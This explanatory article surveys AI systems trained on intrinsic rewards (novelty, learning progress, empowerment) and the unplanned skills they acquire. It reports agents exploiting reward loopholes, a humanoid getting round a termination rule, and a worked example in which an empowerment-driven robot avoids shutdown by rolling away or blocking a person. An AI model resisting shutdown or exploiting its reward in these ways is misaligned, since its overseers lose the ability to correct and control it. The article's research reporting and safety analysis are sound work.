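# Capabilities nobody asked for in AI systems that direct their own learning

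## How a learning system can choose its own goals

Most machine-learning systems practise what their developers give them, such as a labelled dataset, a game with a score, or a list of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Other systems choose what to practise. Their developers give them a general drive, such as a preference for unfamiliar situations or for activities at which they are improving, and their experience then determines which skills they gain. Researchers have built such systems since about 1990, first in small simulated worlds and on robots, and more recently with language models. Because nobody specifies these skills in advance, nobody can check them all before the system learns them, and some may turn out to be harmful.

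### Task rewards and intrinsic rewards

These systems are usually trained with reinforcement learning. A program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent to favor actions that lead to a higher total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones, but the agent can still learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the mathematics does not specify where the reward comes from.

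In most applications, people supply a task reward, such as points in a video game or a measure of the remaining distance in a navigation problem. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own learning or experience. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) illustrates the difference with two students doing mathematics homework, one for the grade and the other out of interest. The learning algorithm is the same for both kinds of reward, so a developer can turn an ordinary agent into a curious one by replacing the reward function.

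The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards is less sharp than the names suggest. Barto calls a formal distinction elusive, since curiosity, usually considered intrinsic, can be a response to a surprising object outside the animal, while the value of a drink of water, usually considered extrinsic, depends on thirst inside it. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, counts a reward as intrinsic if it uses only what the agent observes during its lifetime. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, distinguishes the two by purpose. In a robot, extrinsic rewards reflect the user's goals and bring a benefit when the robot meets them, whereas intrinsic rewards push it to collect knowledge and skills that may become useful later. This delay makes intrinsic rewards hard to evaluate. Baldassarre describes a robotics competition that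 addresses the problem by first letting a simulated robot arm play freely with some objects, then setting it tasks it has never seen.

Developers have a practical reason to do without task rewards. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argued in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that a robot that learns all its life should eventually manage thousands of tasks. With task rewards, someone would have to design a reward for each task by hand, along with easier versions of the task for practice. The declared aim of this research was to produce skills that nobody had specified. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, trace part of this ambition to work by Weng and colleagues around 2000, whose requirements for a developing robot included "tasks unknown at programming time".

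### Novelty, learning progress and control

Three drives recur in the literature. The first rewards the agent for novelty, which means reaching states it has rarely met or predicts badly. The second rewards learning progress, measured as a fall in the agent's prediction errors or a rise in its success rate on some activity. Progress measured by success rate is usually called competence progress. The third rewards control, favouring situations in which the agent's actions have a large and predictable effect on what it observes next. The best-known measure of control is empowerment, which expresses that effect in bits.

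A drive can also guide an agent's choice of goals. The agent may generate a description of a state it could bring about, such as a box with its lid open, train itself to reach that state, and use its competence progress to decide which goal to practise next. Sigaud and colleagues assign self-generated goals a large role in open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps producing things that an observer finds new, with no fixed end point.

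*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the obvious way to make a program curious and the correction that this method needs. Barto mentions a forerunner, Lenat's 1976 program AM, which used hand-written rules of "interestingness" to guide its search, but Baldassarre credits Schmidhuber with the first computational version of intrinsic motivation.

The agent in this design has a world model, a module that learns to predict what the agent will observe after each action. In another paper of the same year, Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding the agent whenever the model's prediction failed. The agent then seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from them, its errors shrink, the reward falls and the agent moves on. Schmidhuber described this cycle as curiosity and boredom.

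The cycle fails when outcomes are random. Practice cannot improve predictions of a fair coin, so the agent keeps making errors, keeps being rewarded and does not move on. Oudeyer and colleagues give the example of a robot with this reward that might keep driving fast into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce, which is useless and can be dangerous.

Schmidhuber fixed this by rewarding the model's expected improvement instead of its error. An extra module learned how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation, and the agent's reward at each step was the change in that reliability, plus any task reward. He tested this in an environment of 100 states whose responses were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on states where it could still learn.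 Schmidhuber gives the result in one paragraph and leaves the details to a technical report, so it is better evidence that the method can work than of how large the gain usually is.

Schmidhuber sees curiosity as a way to build a better predictive model, with control following from that. Barto instead sees prediction as useful because it helps an animal or a robot control its surroundings, so he thinks an intrinsic reward should favour broad, reusable skills. He left the question to be resolved later. The disagreement matters for safety because a skill for changing the world can do harm more directly than a good forecast can.

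### The learning-progress formula

Oudeyer and colleagues worked out a version of learning progress for a robot with continuous movements. Their program sorts the robot's experience into regions, which are groups of similar situations, and keeps a separate predictor and a separate record of errors for each region. For any one region, let ē(t) stand for the average prediction error over the most recent window of trials, and ē(t − τ) for the same average τ trials earlier. Learning progress is the fall from the older average to the newer one:

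LP(t) = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Each average typically covers about 25 trials, and the two windows are 15 trials apart. To choose an action, the program lists candidates, looks up the learning progress of the region each one falls into, and picks the one whose region has the highest progress. It also acts at random, typically 35% of the time, so it keeps checking the other regions.

The division into regions is essential because, without it, a robot that switched from a hard activity to an easy one would be rewarded for the sudden drop in error even though it had learned nothing.

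An invented example with three activities makes the arithmetic plain.

| Activity | Earlier average error | Recent average error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already mastered | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Pure noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

A reward for raw error would send the agent to the noise, while a reward for learning progress sends it to the learnable activity, whether that is stacking blocks or opening a locked medicine cupboard. The formula is the difference between two averages, with no term for whether anyone wants the skill. If the error on the learnable activity later settles at 0.10, learning progress there also drops to zero, and the agent moves to another activity at which it has begun to improve.

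People show a similar preference, in that their curiosity peaks when they know something about a subject but not everything. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed seven psychological theories of why this happens and argued that the pattern follows from the pursuit of learning progress.

A developer can add the missing term, such as a penalty for opening cupboards, because Schmidhuber's design and that of Oudeyer and colleagues both allow a task reward alongside the intrinsic one. But such a penalty covers only the activities the developer thought of. The robot's circumstances set a firmer limit. Oudeyer and colleagues use the term "progress niches" for activities that a robot can learn with its particular body and sensors, in its environment, at a particular point in its history. A robot without arms will not learn to open the cupboard. The body, tools and world that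 developers provide therefore shape what a curious system learns at least as much as the drive does.

### What the robots learned

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried their drive in a simulation with the same elements as the example above. A wheeled robot could emit sounds, and a toy in the room reacted to the pitch. Some pitches made the toy wander at random. Others made it jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. A third range of pitches made it stand still, so its distance from the robot depended in a more complicated way on the robot's wheel speeds. The robot acted indiscriminately for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the easy pitches and later moved on to the complicated ones. It rarely used the random ones. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the complicated part about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

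The next experiment used a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat. It could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch to bite. Built-in software handled the individual motors, and the robot chose settings such as the angle and strength of a bash. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether an object was in view, in the robot's mouth, or swinging in front of it. One toy was suitable for biting and another for bashing, but nothing in the program linked the movements to the toys. The robot had to predict its sensor readings after each action, and learning progress was its only reward.

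In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in detail, successful bites and bashes were extremely rare at first. After a while, the robot did little except move its head. It then went through a period of biting in all directions and one of bashing in all directions, without facing the toys. Next, it spent some time looking around one of the objects. Then it began to bite the right toy frequently and successfully, and finally to bash the other one.

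A run on the real robot took hours, so the researchers trained a simulator on several thousand of its recorded actions and repeated the experiment 200 times in simulation. The simulated robot went through a period of repeated, successful biting in every run and a similar period of bashing in 78% of them. Oudeyer and colleagues remark that nobody had programmed the robot for bashing. In 34% of the runs, it went through the full progression from looking, to badly aimed actions, to well-aimed ones.

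That remark is true in a narrow sense. The movements were built in, and two of the three sensors responded to just the events that a successful bite or bash produces. The robot learned where to aim and that it had to look at the toy while bashing it. A designer who looked over the toys, movements and sensors could have guessed that it would learn these things. The order of events was harder to foresee because it varied. In one of the simulated runs, well-aimed bashing came before every other focused activity.

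### Three questions about a new skill

The statement that a system taught itself something nobody asked for runs several claims together. Three questions separate them.

**Was the skill new, or only elicited?** A capability is what a system can do when it tries, or when someone makes it try. Elicitation means bringing out a capability that the system already has, through prompting, tools or light training. Mistaking an elicited skill for a new one is a serious risk with language models, because training on huge amounts of text leaves them with abilities that ordinary use never reveals. To avoid underestimating such abilities, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign its safety and security chapter to test their models with at least state-of-the-art elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous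 Capability Evaluations* (2025). Developers can do this by adjusting prompts, tools, fine-tuning and the computing time that a model may spend on an answer, for example. If testers skip these steps before a period of self-directed learning, they may record a zero for a skill that the system already had, and later attribute the skill to the learning. A fair comparison requires equally thorough elicitation before and after the learning.

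Designers can intend a skill to different degrees. Some name the exact skill they want, while others never consider that it might arise. Oudeyer and colleagues were between these extremes. They wanted their robot to discover what it could do with its surroundings, and they chose the toys, but they set no reward for biting or bashing.

**Was the capability outside the intended scope, and was it dangerous?** The intended scope is the set of skills and uses the developers had in mind when they set up the training. A robot dog that learns to roll a ball off the mat may have gone outside that scope without harming anyone, while a program that developers train to break into test networks gains a dangerous skill that they intended.

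How dangerous a skill is depends partly on the system's propensity, which is what it tends to do when free to choose. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether existing benchmarks serve the EU's rules, lists capabilities and propensities separately among the sources of systemic risk. The essay *thinking about propensity evaluations*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. The model's propensity was to refuse requests for harmful text, as it usually did, but it was capable of writing such text and did so when users got round its safeguards.

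What a curious agent does can also differ from what it is able to do, because it stops being rewarded for what it has mastered. The robot on the play mat bites the toy repeatedly while its predictions about biting improve. When they stop improving, the reward disappears and the robot turns to something else, but it still has in memory the experience it needs to aim a bite. An observer who arrived then would see few bites and could wrongly conclude that the robot had never learned how.

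## Agents rewarded for novelty in games and simulations

Novelty is the easiest of the three drives to program, and since 2018 researchers have tested it at scale on video games, mazes and simulated robots. Their agents learned to finish game levels, walk and pick up objects without a task reward. Some also developed unplanned habits, such as lingering near things that could kill them.

### How a prediction error becomes a reward

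Many of these agents use the reward that Schmidhuber first proposed and then corrected in 1991, the error of a predictive model. At each step the agent sees an image of the game, x(t), and takes an action, a(t). A neural network predicts what will come next. The game then produces the real next image, x(t + 1), and the program measures how far off the prediction was. That distance is the reward:

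r(t) = ‖f(x(t), a(t)) − φ(x(t + 1))‖²

Here f is the predicting network, and φ is a function that reduces an image to a shorter list of numbers, called features. The double bars stand for the distance between the predicted list and the real one. Training then updates both the agent and the predictor, so an agent that earns a large reward the first time it opens a door earns almost nothing the hundredth time.

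The choice of features matters because small, irrelevant details can dominate the error when a network predicts every pixel. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of features. Raw pixels worked badly in every environment. Features from a network with random, untrained weights worked surprisingly well, as did "inverse dynamics" features. The latter come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from two successive images, so they mostly register things the agent can affect.

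### Playing without the score

The study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, a juggling task, a simulated ant with eight joints, and two mazes. In the main experiments, the agents never received the score, which the researchers used only to measure results. The researchers also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because it reveals part of the task. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, for example, an agent that earns a point for every moment it stays alive will get a high score.

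Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Beating random play is a weak test, and curious agents failed it in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey. In others they came close to agents trained on the score. Curiosity helps in Breakout because each brick that disappears makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so hitting bricks earns intrinsic reward. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which earns little intrinsic reward because the agent has seen it many times, so the agent learns to stay alive.

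In Super Mario Bros., an agent that gathered experience from 2,048 copies of the game at once, instead of the usual 128, reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In Pong, where curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that the program imitating the Atari console broke. It began to cycle through background colours and stopped responding to the players. A simulated ant learned something like walking.

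Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches human goals in these games partly because of how the games are designed. Designers arrange a game so that a player who keeps finding new things also makes progress and raises the score. Office networks and chemistry laboratories aren't designed this way, so the match in games is weak evidence about what a curious agent would learn there.

### The noisy television

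Random events attract agents rewarded for novelty, a problem Schmidhuber had set out to correct. Researchers call it the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a screen full of static and never leaves it.

Burda and colleagues trained agents in a maze of nine rooms where the only task reward was a single point for reaching the farthest room. Agents without a curiosity reward never reached it, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that switched it to a random channel. With the television there, the curious agents learned far more slowly, although some still came to reach the goal consistently after much longer training. An agent could now produce surprises at any time by changing the channel, without learning anything about the maze.

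The team did not see this effect in the first study's games. Rewarding learning progress would stop the television from attracting the agent, but the researchers thought this would take a lot of computation and be hard to do at scale. Later in 2018, a group with many of the same members tried another remedy.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, changed what the network has to predict. The method has four steps.

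1. Before training, the program creates a target network with random weights and never changes it. The target converts any screen image into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same image always gives the same list.
2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same image and produces its own list.
3. The squared distance between the two lists is the agent's reward for reaching that screen.
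4. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this distance on the screens that the agent has visited.

If f is the target and f̂ the predictor, the reward for an image x is:

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The predictor matches the target well on images like those it was trained on and poorly on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an image is. The researchers tested this with handwritten digits by training a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit the training set included, the lower the predictor's error was on new images of it.

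The method copes better with chance because the predictor only has to describe the current image, which always has one right answer, rather than forecast what comes next. Images of heads and tails both soon become familiar, so coin flips stop earning much novelty reward. Noise could still distract the agent if a screen kept showing pictures unlike any it had seen before.

The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and dodges traps in a level of 24 rooms. Players earn points so rarely that ordinary agents make little progress. Agents that received only the novelty reward consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. To reach new rooms, they picked up keys and opened doors, which also earned points. But their scores did not stay high, because an agent had no reason to repeat what had become routine. A tester who looked only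 at the final score would have underestimated what they had done earlier.

When the researchers added the score to the reward, the agents averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for human players and 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a novelty reward. An agent that received the older kind of curiosity reward, for errors in predicting the next screen, averaged only 400. It spent its time going back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random moments, so an agent in a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it across. This randomness unintentionally kept producing prediction errors, and therefore rewards, as a noisy television would.

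Burda and colleagues concluded that the new method handles the consequences of short-term choices but not plans over long periods. To finish the level, a player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find. The agent earned too little reward for saving keys and rarely did so.

### Dancing with skulls

A short section of the paper, "Dancing with skulls", describes how an agent that had all the points it could reliably get often settled into interacting with potentially dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. In Pitfall!, the researchers saw similar behaviour.

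Burda and colleagues suggest that this "might be related" to the difficulty of reaching such states, which makes them rarer in the agent's past experience than safe ones. An unskilled agent that approaches a skull usually dies at once, so the predictor trains on few images of a character in mid-jump above one. Its error on those images therefore stays high, which keeps the reward high.

The paper bases this on watching the agents play. It doesn't report how often the behaviour occurred or any experiment that tests the explanation. These agents were also rewarded for their game score, not only for novelty.

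Another design choice may have contributed. The researchers did not let a "game over" cut off an agent's expected future novelty reward, because they thought this would make it too averse to risk. They compare the agent to a player who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room, and for whom the only real penalty for failing is replaying the beginning. That is reasonable in a video game, but the designer of a physical robot would have to add a penalty for accidents to the reward, because the novelty term would not include one.

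If the explanation is right, it applies beyond skulls. Wherever accidents are rare because people or machines avoid them, dangerous situations are also unfamiliar, so a reward for novelty favours them.

### Skills that appear and disappear

The game studies mostly measured scores and rooms reached. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tracked the behaviours of two simulated robots. They trained the robots with a method they named SelMo, whose only reward was the prediction error of a world model. One robot was an arm with a three-fingered gripper, in a bin with slanted walls and two cubes, and the other was a humanoid with 20 joints. Each practised for 100,000 episodes of up to 20 seconds for the arm and 10 seconds for the humanoid.

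| Episodes, roughly | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pushes both cubes around, then up the slanted walls | Learns to stay upright |
| 15,000 | Prefers the red cube and begins to lift it for sustained periods | Stumbles forwards and backwards |
| 25,000–30,000 | Picks up a cube without using the walls | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes out of the workspace | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling backwards, sits down |
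| 55,000 | Continues to move cubes over long distances | Walks with quick turns and leaps backwards safely |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Returns to balancing, now with bent knees and stretches |
| 80,000 | Begins to move both cubes at once | Continues to vary earlier behaviours |

Each timeline comes from a single run, so the order and timing could differ in another run. Groth and colleagues report that recognisable behaviours emerged consistently.

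The simulation ended an episode when the humanoid robot's torso tilted too far, a rule meant to stop it from falling over. The robot lost future reward when an episode ended early, so it first learned to balance. Later it learned to catch itself as it fell backwards, and from there it discovered that it could sit on the ground while keeping its torso within the allowed angle. This did no harm, but it shows how a curious agent can get round a restriction without any reward for doing so.

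Most of these skills did not last. As practice made the red cube's movements predictable, the reward for lifting it shrank, and the arm learned to do something else, such as carrying the cube out of the workspace. Groth and colleagues explain that the new behaviour overwrites the old one because a single neural network controls the arm. They therefore saved a copy of the network, called a snapshot, every 100 episodes.

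To test whether the saved behaviours were useful, the researchers trained a new arm to lift the red cube and let it draw on five randomly chosen snapshots. Snapshots from the first 10,000 episodes helped less than those from the next 20,000. With the later ones, the new arm learned about as fast as an arm whose training included hand-designed rewards for reaching and moving the cube. A skill that had disappeared from the original robot's behaviour could therefore still be reused from a saved snapshot.

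A safety test at the end of training can therefore miss what a system could do halfway through. Even testing every snapshot can miss capabilities that nobody wrote a test for. Groth and colleagues scored snapshots of the arm on reaching and lifting, and of the humanoid on walking, but they had no test for balancing cubes on their corners, so they learned about it from watching the robot. A low score for lifting late in training also doesn't show whether the arm had lost the capability or only the propensity.

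### Hide-and-seek as a contrast

Agents can also develop unplanned skills when they are rewarded for an ordinary task rather than for novelty, as in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues describe in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Hiders earned a point when all of them were out of sight and lost one when a seeker saw any of them, while seekers earned the opposite. The arena contained boxes, ramps and walls, but agents earned nothing for touching objects. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

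As many as six strategies emerged, one after another. Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and hiders then learned to keep the ramps away from the seekers. Each success gave the other team a new problem, so the competition kept producing harder tasks without anyone writing them.

According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had expected the agents to chase, hide and build forts, but not to "box surf". Seekers learned that they could still move a box while standing on it, and rode boxes around the arena. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies, and that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways. The developers did anticipate that agents might stray too far outside the play area, and penalised them for doing so.

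For comparison, the team trained other agents in the same environment with a count-based novelty reward, which gave agents more for reaching states they had visited less often. One version counted only the positions of the boxes, and another used everything the agents could observe. These agents moved objects around with no apparent direction, and their interactions became less meaningful as the state description grew more complex. OpenAI concluded that competition would be a more scalable way to produce skills relevant to people.

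The comparison favours hide-and-seek somewhat, because the researchers looked for behaviour that people recognise, such as building a shelter, and the rules of the game make shelters useful. In tests on new tasks, the hide-and-seek agents often did slightly better than the novelty-driven ones. They could position boxes precisely to build a shelter, but failed to apply the skill to other tasks after only a little extra training.

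Scale made a clearer difference. Agents that learned from smaller batches of experience never reached the fourth strategy, defence against ramps, in the time allowed. Increasing the number of parallel games had a similar effect in Super Mario Bros. Unplanned skills may therefore appear in a full-sized run even if a developer found none in a small trial.

### Comparing 24 intrinsic rewards

The hide-and-seek agents were rewarded for novelty, which is only one way to encourage exploration. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards in a single learning system, which builds a world model and practises in imagined situations. The paper sorts the rewards into three families. Curiosity rewards depend on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy rewards favour states unlike those the agent has visited,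 and competency rewards favour actions or skills whose outcomes the agent can reliably tell apart.

Each agent first explored without influence from a task reward. The researchers then tested how useful its world model was for tasks such as walking, handling objects in a simulated kitchen, and playing Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools. Across 25 tasks with simulated bodies, many of these agents did as well as agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, which requires long sequences of steps, the best reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task.

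The agents then practised Craftax with its normal reward for 500,000 steps. The best of them scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best agent had already explored for 5 million steps, so it needed fewer steps with the task reward, but not fewer steps overall. Its intrinsic reward, called Never Give Up, multiplies how different a state is from others in the same episode by how unfamiliar it is over the agent's lifetime, which random network distillation estimates.

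Curiosity rewards did best overall, but no single reward was best everywhere. Simple versions often matched or beat elaborate ones, so a developer does not need a sophisticated reward to get broadly useful learning. Keller and colleagues measured usefulness for later tasks and did not look for dangerous skills. Their results are still relevant to such skills, because a world model built through free exploration gave agents a head start on tasks they had never practised, which could include tasks that people do not approve of.

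### Would a very curious AI be safe?

Some people have proposed curiosity as a safeguard. In July 2023, while describing the plans of his new company xAI, Elon Musk said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin (2023) reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*. He argued that a superintelligence would want to keep people around because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting. TechCentral reported that xAI would aim for curiosity and truth-seeking rather than explicitly program morality into its AI. Musk objected to programming morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

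The blogger Scott Alexander shared that concern but rejected the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. An AI that finds people interesting might learn more from their suffering than from their happiness, or might split them into treatment and control groups. It might also learn what it wanted to know about human flourishing and move on to something else.

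The experiments give this last point some support, since the robot arm moved on from lifting its cube once the reward for doing so had shrunk. Musk's best reply is that people are much harder to predict than cubes, but a reward for unpredictability does not single out people, as the television in the maze showed. Alexander made the same point about formal definitions of complexity, which can rate random noise as more complex than a human being. The skulls raise a further difficulty, because the situations that a city's inhabitants work hardest to avoid, such as fires and collisions, are among those a curious agent would have seen least. All this evidence comes from small agents with simple formulas, and a superintelligence might judge what is interesting quite differently, but the evidence does show that "interesting" has no built-in connection with "good for the people involved".

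Alexander's second objection was that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Developers could reward a system whenever it acted curious, but it might acquire a related goal that fits the same examples. For instance, it could value certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. The agents in games avoid part of this problem because their reward is a formula their designers wrote, but the designers still did not foresee the doorway or the skulls. Alexander preferred an AI that follows orders, because its owner could ask it to be curious and later tell it to stop.

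*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, combines both objections. It cites an incident in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" while under instructions not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The incident is evidence that developers struggle to control what a model does, but it is weak evidence about curiosity, because the instructions concerned something else. The supplement adds that an AI that did care about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

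Years earlier, Yudkowsky had made a more technical objection to a proposal by Schmidhuber. A program can compress data by finding regularities in it, and Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) treats the compressed version as a simplified explanation of the data. The agent is rewarded for compression progress, the amount by which learning shortens the description of what it has observed. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) notes Schmidhuber's claim that this drive could explain essential aspects of curiosity, art, science and jokes, and raises two caveats about the idea. At a conference in 2009, Schmidhuber went further and proposed compression progress as the best and most moral goal for an AI.

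Yudkowsky replied from the audience that science and art would not maximise this reward. The AI could do better by building a device that encrypts a long, regular string of digits and then reveals the key. Suppose the device encrypts a million ones with a 256-bit key. The result looks random, so the AI needs about a million bits to store it. Once the key appears, a few hundred bits are enough to describe the whole string. The AI has gained almost a million bits of compression without learning anything about the world, and it can start again with a new key.

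The encryption device gets past the learning-progress remedy for the noisy television because its output looks like noise but does become predictable. The objection shows where the highest reward lies, but doesn't show that a particular system would find it. The agent in the doorway of Montezuma's Revenge did find such a loophole in the cruder reward based on prediction error, while the encryption device remains a thought experiment.

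Researchers still study compression progress, but in a more modest role. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat it as a guide to which tasks or data a self-improving system should learn from next. A system that used it only for that purpose might waste time on encrypted strings of ones, but this is a far smaller problem than an AI valuing those strings above everything else.

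## Agents that maximise their own control

A reward for control does not shrink once an agent has mastered something, unlike rewards for novelty and learning progress. A door the agent can open gives it more places to go, no matter how often it has used the door.

The usual measure of control is empowerment. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced it in *Empowerment* as a quantity that any animal or robot could try to increase, whatever its body or task. They sum up the resulting drive as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Their examples include money in a bank account, social rank among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium, which all give an organism more options.

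### Empowerment as channel capacity

Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, like a telephone line. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and receives it through its own sensors n steps later. If different sequences lead to observations that the agent can tell apart, much of the message gets through. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, which is the most information it can carry:

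E = max I(A; S′), over all choices of p(a)

Here A is the sequence of actions, S′ is the observation that follows the last one, and p(a) is the probability with which the agent picks each sequence. I(A; S′), called mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the observation before the actions are known, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one fair coin toss.

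Random events add nothing to empowerment, because knowing the agent's actions does not help to predict them. A television that shows a random channel, which held up the curious agents in the maze, therefore adds zero bits. A television with a remote control that selects any of 32 channels would give five bits of empowerment to an agent that could do nothing else, even if it had watched all of the channels many times.

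In a deterministic world, the actions settle the outcome completely, so H(S′ | A) is zero. The agent gets the most out of the channel by making every reachable observation equally likely, and the formula reduces to the logarithm of their number, N:

E = log₂ N

Suppose a robot on a square grid has three turns. On each turn it can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. Its only sensor registers its position.

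| Situation | Cells where the robot could end up | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 1 | 0 |
| Dead end of a corridor | 4 | 2 |
| Corner of a large room | 10 | 3.32 |
| Beside a wall, far from any corner | 16 | 4 |
| Middle of a large room | 25 | 4.64 |

In up to three moves, a robot at a dead end can reach 4 cells, counting its own, while a robot in the middle of a room can reach 25. Empowerment here rises with the number of reachable cells, so a robot programmed to always move towards higher empowerment will leave dead ends and corners.

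It will also open doors. Suppose the dead end is a closed door with another corridor behind it, and the robot has an extra action that opens the door. While the door is closed, the robot could use one move to open it and two to walk through, which gives it six possible final cells, or 2.58 bits. Once the door is open, the robot has seven, or 2.81 bits.

A switched-off robot stays in one place whatever its program selects, so it has no empowerment. If the robot's world model predicts that a person is about to reach its off switch, the program will favour any action that prevents this, such as rolling away or blocking the path. The robot's tendencies to open doors and to avoid shutdown both follow from counting the places it could go, and nobody gave it a reward or penalty for either.

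The agent's behaviour depends on how many moves ahead it looks. A robot that looks three moves ahead will ignore a person who is still ten moves from the switch. It also depends on whether the agent must commit to the whole sequence in advance, as in the original definition. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) instead uses a "closed-loop" version, in which the agent can observe and adjust as it goes. This can give it more control over random events, such as a door that opens unpredictably.

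Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive, so the drive favours any ability with a visible effect. Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent that has eyes but lives in total darkness. If eyes have any disadvantage, evolution towards higher empowerment will remove them. But if the agent can produce a flash of light, evolution will preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

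Researchers tested a simple version of this idea by evolving the movements of an agent on a grid with a signal source at its centre. The agent's sensor had 16 states and gave a rough direction to the source. Near the source, four movements were enough to reach the maximum of 4 bits of control. Farther away, the agent could not travel far enough to change the direction much, so the best designs had only two or three movements and reached 2.8 bits.

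### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

An agent can gain empowerment by going somewhere better or by improving the place where it is. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) studied the second possibility in a simulated world of blocks inspired by Minecraft. At each turn the agent could step in one of four directions, pick up or put down a block of earth in one of six neighbouring positions, destroy the block it was carrying, or do nothing. For each action, the program tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted the different positions where the agent ended up. The agent then took the action with the highest count.

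The first experiment gave this program three bodies. An agent that could climb one block at a time usually dug into the ground and used the earth to build staircases to the upper levels. A flying agent dug down through the middle of its world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it. An agent that could not climb mostly stayed where it was, because it could never have got out of a hole. The climbing and flying agents each made a world that suited their own body better than the other's.

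In the second experiment, a stream of lava divided the world into a small part, where the agent started, and a larger one. The researchers set no penalty for dying, but an agent next to lava died and its movements stopped having any effect, which reduced the number of positions it could reach to one. The agent typically fetched a block from a safe distance, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side. Nearly all agents did this immediately, although the program contained no plan for a bridge. Picking up the block and placing it over the lava each increased the number of positions the agent could reach.

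The third experiment let lava spread from one corner across the whole surface. Most agents ended up on a small island of earth they had built above the lava. Others dug a cave and closed the entrance behind them, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

Salge and colleagues concede that a large penalty for touching lava would also keep an agent alive. They add that such an agent would only avoid the lava, whereas theirs also built bridges and dug tunnels to increase its mobility. A developer could have foreseen this general tendency, because the program counted only the positions the agent could reach. The particular solutions were harder to foresee, since the same program produced the island, the cave and the dam from the same starting position, and they differed only because of random sampling.

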